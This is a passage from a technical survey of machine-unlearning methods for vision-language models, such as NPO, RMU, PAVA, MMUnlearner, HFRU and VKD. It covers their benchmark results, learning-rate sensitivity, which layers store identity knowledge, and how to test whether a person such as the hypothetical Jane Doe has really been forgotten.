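| IDK | 60.8 | 69.7 | 36.6 | 71.0 | 2 |
| KL Min | 47.3 | 68.9 | 23.6 | 57.6 | 3 |
| SCRUB | 19.2 | 69.5 | 36.6 | 67.8 | 4 |
| RMU | 4.5 | 65.7 | 33.3 | 51.2 | 5 |
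| MANU | 60.1 | 63.8 | 42.0 | 46.2 | 6 |
| LLMU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 7 |
| GA | 64.8 | 61.0 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 8 |
| NPO | 72.1 | 69.2 | 44.1 | 44.0 | 9 |

**Qwen3-VL-8B**

| Method | Forget, image questions | Keep, image questions | Forget, average | Keep, average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.8 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 71.5 | |
| SCRUB | 3.1 | 84.1 | 16.4 | 75.4 | 1 |
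| GADiff | 13.9 | 56.7 | 7.6 | 61.2 | 2 |
| IDK | 65.2 | 53.8 | 35.8 | 67.2 | 3 |
| RMU | 2.5 | 84.3 | 38.0 | 69.4 | 4 |
| MANU | 49.7 | 76.3 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 5 |
| LLMU | 86.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 6 |
| KL Min | 88.8 | 86.8 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 7 |
| GA | 67.8 | 64.8 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 8 |
| NPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 9 |

Older, simple methods ranked first on both models, though none of the nine methods removed the targets while keeping the other concepts. On Qwen3-VL-8B, GADiff lowered accuracy on image questions about the targets from 88.8% to 13.9%, but also lowered accuracy on retained concepts from 86.7% to 56.7%. SCRUB preserved the retained concepts, but the model still answered 41% of multiple-choice text questions about the targets correctly. Chew and colleagues conclude that removing real, pre-trained knowledge from VLMs is still unsolved.

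GA and NPO came last on both models. They damaged forgotten and retained concepts alike, with almost equal averages for the two. Chew and colleagues describe both methods without a retain term, which probably explains why NPO did so much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. For this kind of task, what a developer adds to protect other knowledge may matter more than the exact form of the forgetting term.

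GADiff, SCRUB and RMU pushed some multiple-choice scores far below the 25% expected from guessing. The ranking counts this as extra forgetting, even though a model can score that low simply because it no longer gives valid answers.

Second, GADiff, SCRUB and IDK train on the retained answers, so they can teach the model facts it didn't know. With IDK, LLaVA's fill-in-the-blank accuracy on retained image questions rose from 40.4% to 87.8%. Such gains can hide losses in other scores when the scores are averaged. Capping each retained score at its starting value removes these gains. With this cap, GADiff still ranks first on LLaVA, but KL Min moves up to second and IDK drops from second to fourth. On Qwen, SCRUB and GADiff keep the top two places.

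### How the learning rate changes the winner

Many benchmarks train every method with the same settings. Chew and colleagues show why this is unreliable by running KL Min and RMU on LLaVA-1.5-7B with two shared learning rates. At $10^{-5}$, KL Min had almost no effect and RMU clearly won. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min won by a wide margin. Two papers that each used only one of these rates would therefore rank the methods in opposite order.

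A single method can also seem useless at most learning rates. Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates when using IDK to remove Qwen3-VL-8B's knowledge of fruits. After eight epochs, only the highest, $2 \times 10^{-4}$, had worked, while the other three had left accuracy on fill-in-the-blank image questions about the targets almost unchanged. In VGID's comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GA, KL Min and NPO barely changed the ROUGE-L score on the forget set (from 0.567 to between 0.555 and 0.565). Learning rates that were too low could produce this pattern, so the comparison doesn't establish that VGID is better than well-tuned versions of these methods.

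Chew and colleagues' own learning-rate search may also have stopped at too low a rate. On Qwen3-VL-8B, six of the eight methods that have a learning rate did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher one might have worked better. One of the six, KL Min, had almost no effect even at its highest rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. On LLaVA, where the search went up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, it ranked third.

### Choosing settings without the test data

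A developer who tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the best test score has partly fitted the model to the test. Chew and colleagues avoided this by using only the training examples, but they recommend a separate validation set where there are enough images. A procedure based on theirs, with changes to address the problems above, would be:

1. **Split the data three ways.** For every forgotten and retained concept, put different photographs and wordings into training, validation and test sets. Lock the test set away.
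2. **Fix the score in advance.** Use the average on retained questions minus the average on forgotten ones, with equal weight for image and text questions. Don't reward forgetting below the reference model's score (or below chance, if there is no reference model), and don't reward retained scores above their starting values.
3. **Search separately for each method.** Try at least four learning rates, each two to five times the one before. If the best is at either end of the range, extend the range and continue.
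4. **Tune the method's own settings too**, such as $\beta$ for NPO or the layer and $c$ for RMU, at the learning rate chosen in step 3. Then check neighbouring learning rates again, because the best rate may have changed.
5. **Save the model after every epoch** and score each version on the validation set. With ascent methods, the best version may come early.
6. **Read some answers.** Discard any version that writes gibberish or refuses ordinary questions, whatever its score.
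7. **Repeat the chosen setting with several random seeds.** Chew and colleagues used one seed, so small differences in their ranking, such as the gap of less than 0.1 points between IDK and RMU on Qwen, may be chance.
8. **Run the test set once**, and report the result even if it is worse than the validation score.

For a request like Jane Doe's, the developer may have too few photographs for three sets. It can choose the settings by testing them on other people about whom the model has learned roughly as much, and reserve for the final test all the photographs of her that it doesn't need for training.

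## Choosing which part of the model to change

A developer also has to choose which weights to change during training. If a few layers hold most of the information about Jane Doe, changing only those layers should do less harm to the model's other knowledge and abilities. If the developer chooses the wrong layers, the model may retain her details or lose its ability to interpret images.

Ko and colleagues ran three tests on a LLaVA-1.5-7B that had learned about invented people to find which layers to change, and based their unlearning method, PAVA, on the results. Other researchers choose single weights, single neurons, one layer or the whole vision encoder, and they disagree most about the vision encoder.

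### Causal tracing: which parts the model uses

Causal tracing, introduced earlier, swaps the photograph or the name and then restores one component at a time. Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 40% when shown Jane Doe's photograph (the clean run), so the answer score $S_\theta$ is $-0.92$. With another person's photograph (the corrupted run), the probability drops to 1% and the score to $-4.61$. If restoring one component (the restored run) brings the probability back up to 10%, the score is $-2.30$.

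The indirect effect is how much of the score returns:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{m,\ell,g} = S^{\text{restored}}_{m,\ell,g} - S^{\text{corrupted}}$$

In the example it is 2.30. Here $m$ is the component (hidden state, attention or MLP), $\ell$ is the layer, and $g$ is a group of tokens, such as all the image tokens or the last token before the answer.

As described earlier, the MLPs mattered most in layers 7 to 12 for faces and in layers 0 to 5 for names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern at different depths. The ranking of layers also depended little on who the targets were. When Ko and colleagues traced four other groups of 25 people, three groups gave the same top seven layers as the original targets, and the fourth differed by one layer.

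But a layer may have a large effect without storing the fact, because it may only pass on something that an earlier layer retrieved. Ko and colleagues also cite work on text-only models in which tracing scores did not predict the best layer to edit.

### Weight transplant: which parts store the knowledge

The transplant test needs two copies of the model, one from before it learned about the invented people ($\theta_{\text{pre}}$) and one from after ($\theta_{\text{vanilla}}$). Ko and colleagues copied the weights of one type, $m$, from layers 0 to $N$ of the second model into the first. If those weights store the knowledge, the first model should begin to give the right answers. The gain is the average rise in the answer score on the forget set:

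$$\Delta(m, N) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[S_{\theta_{\text{tr}}(m,N)} - S_{\theta_{\text{pre}}}\big]$$

Here $\theta_{\text{tr}}(m,N)$ is the model that received the weights. Copying both the MLP and the attention weights gave the full effect. Copying only the MLP weights gave 79% of it, and copying only the attention weights gave 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so part of the knowledge is reachable through either type of weight. The contribution of each additional MLP layer, $\Delta(\text{MLP}, N) - \Delta(\text{MLP}, N-1)$, was largest in layers 8 to 15, which overlap with the layers that tracing found for faces.

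The 79% is a share of the gain in log-probability, not a share of answers. If the full transplant raised the probability of "Lyon" from 1% to 40%, 79% of that gain would raise it only to about 18%. The full effect also covers only the language model's weights, so the test can't detect anything the vision encoder or projector learned. The test requires a copy of the model from just before it learned the facts, which no developer has for Jane Doe.

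### Fisher overlap: which parts are safe to change

Even if an MLP stores Jane Doe's city, changing it could harm the model's vision. To estimate that risk, Ko and colleagues asked two kinds of question about each photograph. Knowledge questions need stored facts ("Where does this person live?"), and visual questions need only the picture ("What color is this person's hair?"). For each kind $c$, they measured how sensitive the answer score is to each weight $\theta_j$:

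$$F^{(c)}_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}_{q \in Q^{(c)}_i}\left[\left(\frac{\partial S_\theta}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

This quantity, the diagonal Fisher information, is large when a small change to the weight would change the answer a lot. The Fisher overlap of a module $M$ for person $i$ is the cosine between its two lists of sensitivities:

$$\rho_i(M) = \cos\big(F^{(\text{knowledge})}_{i,M},\, F^{(\text{visual})}_{i,M}\big)$$

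For example, suppose a module has three weights, with sensitivities of (4, 1, 0) for knowledge questions. If the sensitivities for visual questions are (0, 1, 3), the overlap is 0.08, because the two kinds of question depend mostly on different weights. If they are (4, 1, 1), the overlap is 0.97, and an edit that removes knowledge of the city is likely to disturb answers about hair too.

Overlap was highest in the vision encoder and the projector, lower in the language model's attention, and lowest in its MLPs. The order was the same in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ko and colleagues concluded that the MLPs are the safest place to edit.

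The overlap is only a prediction, though. Squaring removes the sign, so the measure can't show whether forgetting the city would push a shared weight in a direction that harms the answer about hair. Ko and colleagues later compared edits in different places within the language model, but they never unlearned anyone by editing the vision encoder.

### PAVA

PAVA ranks the language model's MLP layers by their indirect effect at the image tokens, leaves out layers 0 and 1, and selects as many layers as make up a quarter of the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B these are layers 7 to 13. It then trains LoRA adapters on those MLPs only, with the loss

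$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAA}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid \mathcal{I}, q)\big], \qquad \lambda = 3.$$

The NPO term trains the model to forget. The second term, the visual-attribute anchor, trains it to keep giving its old answers ($a$) to visual questions about the same photographs.

The table shows what each choice contributed when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was made to forget 5% of the people in MLLMU-Bench. The figures are the percentages of image questions the model answered correctly.

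| What the training changes | Targets | Other invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before unlearning) | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| The whole language model, NPO only | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| Seven top-ranked MLPs, NPO only | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Seven top-ranked MLPs with the anchor (PAVA) | 36.0 | 74.9 |
| Seven middle-ranked MLPs, NPO only | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Seven lowest-ranked MLPs, NPO only | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Seven random MLPs, NPO only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
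| Attention in the layers where its effect peaks | 74.0 | 76.5 |

The choice of layers made a large difference. Changing the lowest-ranked or randomly chosen MLPs ruined the model, and changing attention removed little knowledge, even though tracing had found a strong effect there. Lower learning rates might have made the poor choices look less bad.

After PAVA, the model still answered over a third of the questions about the targets correctly. Some of these answers may be guesses, since the judge (GPT-4o-mini) accepted any answer that shared a specific fact with the right one, such as the same country. Ko and colleagues had no reference model to measure how often guessing works. Their percentages are consistent with a test of 50 questions, which would give a sampling error of about 7 points, and they ran each experiment only once.

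PAVA's results were weaker in other tests. When it was used to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B forget 10% of the people, correct answers about them dropped only from 89% to 73%. On Qwen3-VL-8B they dropped from 80% to 62%, the same as when NPO was applied to the whole language model. But PAVA preserved more knowledge about other people on that model, with 75.1% of answers about them still correct, compared with 62.1% for NPO. Choosing the layers this way therefore seems to protect other knowledge more reliably than it increases forgetting.

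Because the model uses different layers for names and faces, a developer can also handle text and image questions separately. Ko and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, unlearning text questions first and image questions second. When they trained the whole language model, accuracy on image questions about the targets fell only from 72% to 64%, while accuracy on text questions about other people halved from 36% to 18%. When they trained only the layers for each type of question, the first fell to 38% and the second to 34%. However, accuracy on image questions about other people fell further, from 69% to 59%, compared with 65% when they trained the whole language model.

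### MMUnlearner: a mask over single weights

PAVA selects whole layers. MMUnlearner, the method from Huo and colleagues, decides for each weight separately. It also uses squared gradients, this time of the training loss on the original model, and compares two sets of questions. The set $T$ holds image questions about the targets. The set $P$ holds everything the model should keep, which includes text questions about the targets as well as both kinds of question about other people. A weight gets a 1 in the mask if it matters at least as much for $T$ as for $P$:

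$$m_j = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \frac{\big(\partial \mathcal{L}(T;\theta_0)/\partial\theta_j\big)^2}{\big(\partial \mathcal{L}(P;\theta_0)/\partial\theta_j\big)^2} \ge 1, \qquad m_j = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The update is gradient difference with the mask applied to the forgetting part:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(-m \odot \nabla\mathcal{L}(D_f;\theta) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(D_r;\theta)\big)$$

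The operation $\odot$ multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's entry in the mask. The forgetting term can change a weight whose squared gradient is 0.8 on $T$ and 0.5 on $P$, but if the values are 0.2 and 0.5, only the retain term can change the weight.

The figures below are accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MLLMU-Bench, in percent.

| Model | Targets, from picture | Targets, from name | Other invented people, from picture |
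|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.8 → 31.2 | 38.4 → 34.2 | 45.2 → 44.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.2 → 44.0 | 55.0 → 54.4 | 56.0 → 56.0 |

MMUnlearner brought LLaVA's image accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. None of the four other methods tested, including gradient difference and NPO, brought it below 40.0%. The Qwen model kept much more of its accuracy under MMUnlearner. In LLaVA, most of the weights that MMUnlearner changed were in the middle MLP and attention layers, which partly agrees with where Ko and colleagues found identity information.

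### MANU: removing neurons

A neuron in an MLP is one of the units between its two matrices. MANU, from *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compares how much each neuron contributes to the forget set and to the retain set, then prunes those that contribute most to the forget set.

One simple score for this comparison is the neuron's average activity, ignoring signs. If $z_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on example $x$, then

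$$I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} |z_n(x)|, \qquad \text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n)}.$$

If a neuron's average activation is 3 on photographs of Jane Doe and 0.5 on photographs of everyone else, its score is 6, and it would be among the first removed.

In the original paper, MANU ranks first or second in all tests on LLaVA and Idefics2. The paper argues that gradient ascent sometimes forgets more, but only by damaging the model. MANU did much worse when Ko and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 84% to 46%, but accuracy on other invented people fell about as much, from 83.4% to 45.7%, so MANU had removed knowledge about invented people in general. A single neuron probably helps to recall many people, and pruning it removes all of its functions.

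### SLUG: one layer, one gradient

*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) introduced SLUG, which changes a single layer. It computes gradients once, on small samples of forget and retain examples, and uses them to choose the layer and the direction of the change. The computation required therefore grows with the size of those samples rather than the size of the training data.

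The main test was on CLIP. After SLUG removed a person such as Elon Musk, CLIP's five best guesses for that person's photographs never included the right name, while its matches for other people changed only slightly. It still correctly classified 60.0% of ImageNet, a collection of images of everyday objects, and 58.3% of a set of celebrity faces.

SLUG failed when other researchers applied it to a complete VLM. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. It stopped the model from naming three public figures in 95.7% of photographs, but the model then named seven others correctly in only 22.3% of photographs, down from 80.6%. The model's average on general benchmarks also dropped from 59.9 to 26.3. The settings may have been wrong for this model, because a single large step is hard to correct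 afterwards.

### HFRU: reinforcement learning on the vision encoder

Jia and colleagues argue that training the language model teaches it to avoid a name while the vision encoder still recognises the face. Their own method, HFRU, changes only the vision encoder. It works in two stages:

1. **Break the old link.** Train on the targets' photographs with other people's names as the answers.
2. **Reward good answers.** For each photograph, let the model write five answers, score them, and make the better ones more likely.

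Stage 2 uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). An answer $y$ about a target gets the reward

$$R_{\text{forget}}(y) = -\lambda_1 \cdot (\text{number of target words in } y) + \lambda_2 \cdot [\,y \text{ contains an acceptable substitute}\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 otherwise. For faces, $\lambda_1 = 0.6$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, and the acceptable substitute is the word "sorry". An answer about a person to keep earns 1 if it contains one of the names to keep, and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each reward $r_j$ with the others in its group:

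$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage $A_j$ become more likely, and the rest less likely. A KL penalty keeps the model from moving too far. For Jane Doe, a group could look like this, with "Doe" as the target word:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "This is Jane Doe." | −0.6 | −1.10 |
| "Her name is Jane Doe." | −0.6 | −1.10 |
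| "This is Anna Smith." | 0 | 0.34 |
| "This is Maria Silva." | 0 | 0.34 |
| "Sorry, I can't identify this person." | 0.5 | 1.53 |

It is better for the model to give a false name than the right one, and better still for it to apologize. When Jia and colleagues removed the reward for "sorry", the share of the model's answers about the targets that confidently named the wrong person rose from 1.3% to 99.7%. The reward matters for Jane Doe because her specification rules out false names.

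The ten people in the test were real public figures whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B could already identify. On new photographs, its accuracy at naming the three targets fell from 77.7% to 0.3% after training. Its accuracy on the other seven, whom it was meant to keep naming, rose from 80.6% to 99.7% because the training rewarded naming them. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. When Jia and colleagues trained the language model as well, forgetting was much weaker on questions that suggested the name.

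The experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B is a less clean test of the vision encoder because Jia and colleagues trained the whole model in stage 1. They did this to teach it to refuse, since it tended to name somebody even when it didn't recognise a face.

### VKD: keeping the image features of other people

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, also leave the language model alone. They change the vision side, mainly the deeper MLP layers of the encoder. They argue that a loss on the final answer gives these layers only a weak signal, because the signal first has to travel back through the whole language model. Their method, VKD, adds a loss at the projector's output. For photographs of people to keep, it holds the new image features $f$ close to the original ones $t$:

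$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \beta\,\lVert f - t \rVert^2, \qquad \beta = 0.3$$

The first term raises the loss on image questions about the targets and lowers it on everything else, using a mask like MMUnlearner's. Before training, the method also prunes vision encoder neurons that respond much more to image questions about the targets than to the material to keep.

The next table shows why the extra protection is necessary. It gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions from MLLMU-Bench. The language model is unchanged in every row after the first.

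| Training on the vision side | Targets | Other invented people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| No protection | 15.8 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
| Mask only | 33.2 | 39.1 | 40.5 |
| Feature loss only | 30.8 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| Mask and feature loss | 29.8 | 45.0 | 46.9 |

Without protection, the model scored below chance on everyone, so it had stopped working. With both protections, it kept nearly all its accuracy on other people. Wang and colleagues also report that leaving the language model unchanged cut the training time by more than half.

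VKD leads MMUnlearner by only 1.4 points on LLaVA's targets and 1.2 on Qwen2-VL-7B's. For other invented people on Qwen2-VL-7B, Wang and colleagues report 56.0% for VKD and 52.6% for MMUnlearner, but Huo and colleagues had reported 56.0% for MMUnlearner.

The results on text questions are also odd. These questions bypass the vision encoder and the projector, so editing only those parts can't change the answers. Yet LLaVA's accuracy on text questions about the targets fell from 38.4% to 24.0% without protection, and to 35.8% with the full method. Huo and colleagues report a similar drop, to 33.0%, after changing only the vision encoder. Perhaps both evaluations included a picture with the text questions. Until someone explains the drop, neither set of text scores is good evidence of what knowledge the model retains about the targets when they are named in text.

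### SAUCE and other methods that act only at inference

*SAUCE* (2025) doesn't train the VLM at all. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, on the activations from the vision encoder's second-to-last layer. In its usual form, a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

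ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Ideally, each entry of $z$ stands for one recognisable thing, such as a beard, a dog or a particular face. SAUCE finds the entries that respond to the target and suppresses them while the model runs, so the features passed to the language model contain less of the target. The paper lists as limitations that training the autoencoder takes a lot of storage for activations and that only one layer was tried.

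When Jia and colleagues tested SAUCE on the ten public figures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the targets in only 6.3% of photographs and the people it was supposed to remember in 70.6%. This was the best balance among the methods they compared with HFRU. But about a fifth of the answers about the targets named the wrong person, and scores on general benchmarks fell by 10 points. On a second task, forgetting dogs and elephants, the model almost stopped naming other objects when it described images.

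Methods that act only at inference leave the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the extra step and recover Jane Doe's name without retraining. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can truthfully say that its service no longer identifies her, but not that it has removed the model's knowledge of her. A filter beside an unchanged model therefore doesn't meet Jane Doe's specification. Lin and colleagues put pruning methods such as MANU in the same group. That grouping is right if the software only switches neurons off while the model runs. If the developer sets those neurons' weights to zero and deletes the original file, the weights have changed and testers can examine the result like any other unlearned model.

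### Is the vision encoder a good place to edit?

The vision encoder and the projector are the riskiest parts to change according to Ko and colleagues' Fisher overlap, but HFRU changes the encoder and reports almost perfect results. The studies differ in how the model learned about the people, what information the questions required, and which other people they tested the model on.

| Study | How the model learned about the people | What the questions ask for | Retained people in training | Effect of editing the vision side on others |
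|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning on invented people, modules not stated | Facts, such as the city | None | Predicted from Fisher overlap, not tested |
| Huo and colleagues | Fine-tuning on invented people, vision encoder included | Facts | Yes | Celebrities: 47.4% → 38.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on invented people with the benchmarks' own code | Facts | Yes, with their image features held in place | Celebrities: 47.4% → 46.9% |
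| Jia and colleagues | Original training, real public figures | Names | Yes, seven people | Same seven people: 80.6% → 99.7% |

In Ko and colleagues' experiments, the location of the knowledge may partly depend on how they trained the model. Their ordinary unlearning runs placed LoRA adapters only in the language model. If they also taught the model about the invented people that way, its vision encoder never changed, and the new knowledge had to be stored in the language model. Jane Doe's face was part of the original training, which may have stored it elsewhere. Huo and colleagues made the vision encoder trainable to imitate a model that learned faces during its original training.

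Whether the removal works also depends on the kind of question asked. Jia and colleagues asked only for names, so HFRU succeeded if the model no longer recognised the face. That should also block image questions about the person's city, which depend on recognition. But the facts would still be in the language model, which HFRU left unchanged on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and typing the person's name would still retrieve them. Although this is the intended result for association removal, it means that editing the vision encoder alone can't achieve concept removal.

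Whether the edit harms recognition of other people seems to depend on who was in the retain set. Jia and colleagues trained on 400 photographs of each of the seven people the model was meant to keep recognizing, then tested on new photographs of the same seven. They didn't test whether the model could still name any of the other celebrities it knew. Huo and colleagues did test celebrities not used in the unlearning, and scores for them fell 9 points when only the vision encoder was edited, compared with 1 point when the language model and projector were edited. They suggest that their mask failed to protect celebrities because the data used to compute it included none. VKD avoided most of that loss by limiting changes to image features.

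A shared test by Lin and colleagues on the same ten public figures shows that the choice of which part of the model to change doesn't determine the outcome. Lin's team and the HFRU team are largely the same people, so the test isn't an independent check of HFRU. The numbers for the two groups of people are the percentages of photographs in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the person correctly.

| Method | Part changed | Targets | People to keep | General benchmarks |
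|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 77.3 | 81.1 | 59.9 |
| HFRU | Vision encoder | 0.3 | 99.1 | 60.5 |
| RAZOR | Vision encoder | 6.0 | 40.3 | 58.8 |
| MMUnlearner | Selected weights | 0.0 | 86.9 | 60.7 |
| SLUG | Selected layer | 4.3 | 21.3 | 26.3 |

RAZOR, another method that edits the vision encoder, halved the model's accuracy on the people it was not supposed to forget. MMUnlearner did nearly as well as HFRU here, but did worse when the question suggested the target's name.

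Ko and colleagues' warning looks right for a developer who has no retained photographs, since unprotected training of the vision side wrecked LLaVA. With a good retain set, editing the vision encoder can work, at least for names. Nobody has yet compared this directly with editing the language model's MLPs, using the same real people and retained data, and testing both celebrities outside that data and descriptions of the targets' own photographs.

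Jane Doe's request requires changes to more than one part of the model. To stop the model from recognising her face, the developer could edit the vision encoder, provided that the developer has photographs of many other people and tests the edit on people who aren't in them. Otherwise, the developer could edit the middle MLPs of the language model, as PAVA does, using only photographs of her. Neither edit is likely to stop the model from giving her home city when a user types her name, so the developer also has to make the model unlearn the answers to text questions about the city, probably by editing the early MLPs that handle names. Those MLPs also help the model recall that she is an architect, which it should still do, so the training data should include text questions about her job with their correct answers.

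## Testing with new images, text-only questions and hints

Once a developer has changed the model, a tester can learn a lot just by asking questions. For Jane Doe, the tester could work through five kinds in this order:

| Step | Example | If the right answer comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New photographs | "What is this person's name?" with a photograph that nobody used in unlearning | The model stopped recognising certain photographs, but not her face |
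| 2. Reworded questions | "Please identify the person in this picture." | It only stopped answering one form of the question |
| 3. Yes/no questions | "Is this Jane Doe?" | It may still link her face to her name, even if it no longer writes the name |
| 4. Text questions with the name | "Where does Jane Doe live?" | The fact is still reachable without a picture |
| 5. Questions with indirect context | "She designs public buildings. Who is she?" with a new photograph | It can still identify her with a little help |

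The tester should start with new photographs, because scores on the training images overstate forgetting. The tester should ask the original model the same questions as the modified one, and ask both about people they should still know. If possible, the tester should also ask a reference model these questions, because a hint makes guessing easier for any model.

### Two ways of asking for a name

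Lin and colleagues tried most of these questions on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using photographs of ten public figures from the VGGFace2 face dataset. The three people to forget were Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne. The tests used 100 held-out photographs of each person.

Each cell in the table gives a forgetting score and a retention score. Forgetting is the percentage of the targets' photographs for which the answer doesn't contain the right name. Retention is the percentage of the other people's photographs for which the answer does contain the right name. For yes/no questions, any answer except "yes" counts as forgetting for the targets, and "yes" counts as retention for the other people. UNDIAL, which is new here, trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to forget.

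| Method | "What's the name…?" | "Please identify…" | "Is the person…?" | Name question with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 23 / 81 | 17 / 81 | 2 / 99 | 10 / 95 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| RMU | 54 / 41 | 98 / 4 | 23 / 94 | 21 / 80 |
| UNDIAL | 100 / 3 | 100 / 5 | 36 / 83 | 99 / 12 |
| RAZOR | 94 / 40 | 93 / 41 | 7 / 95 | 85 / 66 |
| SLUG | 96 / 21 | 75 / 49 | 11 / 95 | 67 / 58 |
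| MMUnlearner | 100 / 87 | 100 / 91 | 59 / 99 | 100 / 97 |
| HFRU | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 99 | 100 / 100 |

Gradient ascent gets perfect forgetting scores throughout, but the resulting model can't name anyone else either. A forgetting score therefore means little without the retention score for the same wording.

RMU's forgetting score rises from 54% to 98% when the question changes from "What's the name of the person in this image?" to "Please identify the person in the image." But retention drops from 41% to 4%, so the new wording mostly stopped the model from naming anyone. With SLUG, the same change made the model better at naming both the people it was meant to forget and those it was meant to remember.

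Rewording a question can also bring back facts that a model seemed to have forgotten. Liu, Chen and colleagues used NPO with pictures to make Qwen3-VL-8B forget facts about real people, places, films and other subjects, then used GPT-4o to reword 11,906 questions about them. On new pictures, accuracy fell by 37 points with the original wording (82.6% to 45.2%) and by 26 points with the new wording (79.4% to 53.8%). Nearly a third of the apparent forgetting therefore depended on the wording. Testers should try several wordings and report the highest accuracy on the targets as well as the average.

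### Yes/no questions

A yes/no question supplies the name, so the model doesn't have to produce it. Several methods that had looked successful did much worse on these questions. MMUnlearner's forgetting score fell from 100% on the open questions to 59%, meaning the model confirmed the right name for 41% of the targets' photographs. RAZOR's fell to 7%, while HFRU's stayed at 96%.

Lin and colleagues attribute HFRU's result to editing the vision encoder, but RAZOR also edits only the encoder and had the lowest score of the seven methods in the table.

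A broken model can pass the forgetting test by never answering "yes", because gibberish and blank answers count the same as a correct "no". After gradient ascent, the model scored 100% for forgetting, but it answered "yes" for only one of the 700 photographs of people it should have remembered.

A model can also answer "yes" without recognising anyone. Before unlearning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the targets in 77% of photographs but answered "yes" for 98% when asked if they showed the target. The name may have helped it recognise the others, or it may tend to agree with any name it is given. Lin and colleagues asked only about the right name, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

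To find out, the tester can show the same photographs with wrong names and compare how often the model answers "yes":

$$\text{recognition} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right name}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong name})$$

| Model | Right name | Wrong name | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the face | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never answers "yes" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
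| Confirms 41%, and rarely agrees with a wrong name | 41% | 5% | 36 points |
| Confirms 41%, whatever the name | 41% | 41% | 0 |

The last two rows are both possible readings of MMUnlearner's result, and they differ greatly in how much the model still recognises.

The wrong names should belong to people of similar age and appearance, or the model could reject them without recognising Jane Doe. The tester should also show other people's photographs and ask "Is this Jane Doe?", because a model that has only learned to answer "no" whenever it reads her name would pass the test on her own photographs. To rule out a broken model, the tester should separately count answers that are neither "yes" nor "no", and require high recognition scores for the people the model should still recognise.

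### Asking by name instead of by picture

The next test replaces the picture with the subject's typed name. If the model loses only its answers to image questions, the result is association removal. If it also loses its answers to text-only questions, the result may be concept removal, or the method may have damaged the model's knowledge in general.

Chew and colleagues compared image and text questions on held-out examples of the real concepts in GEMMU. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 2.5% of multiple-choice image questions about the targets, but 83.9% of text questions. Results were similar for fill-in-the-blank questions (1.7% and 76.9%).

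The table shows the percentage of its original score that the model lost across multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and written answers. The two columns for retained concepts apply Chew and colleagues' calculation to their scores for those concepts.

| Method, Qwen3-VL-8B | Targets, from picture | Targets, from name | Retained concepts, from picture | Retained concepts, from name | Chew and colleagues' label |
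|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 96.2 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.5 | Association |
| SCRUB | 97.5 | 58.5 | 0.7 | 11.0 gained | Association |
| GADiff | 93.3 | 86.1 | 18.4 | 10.7 | Whole concept |
| MANU | 50.5 | 56.8 | 19.6 | 25.3 | Whole concept |
| Gradient ascent | 50.3 | 49.6 | 52.5 | 47.1 | Whole concept |

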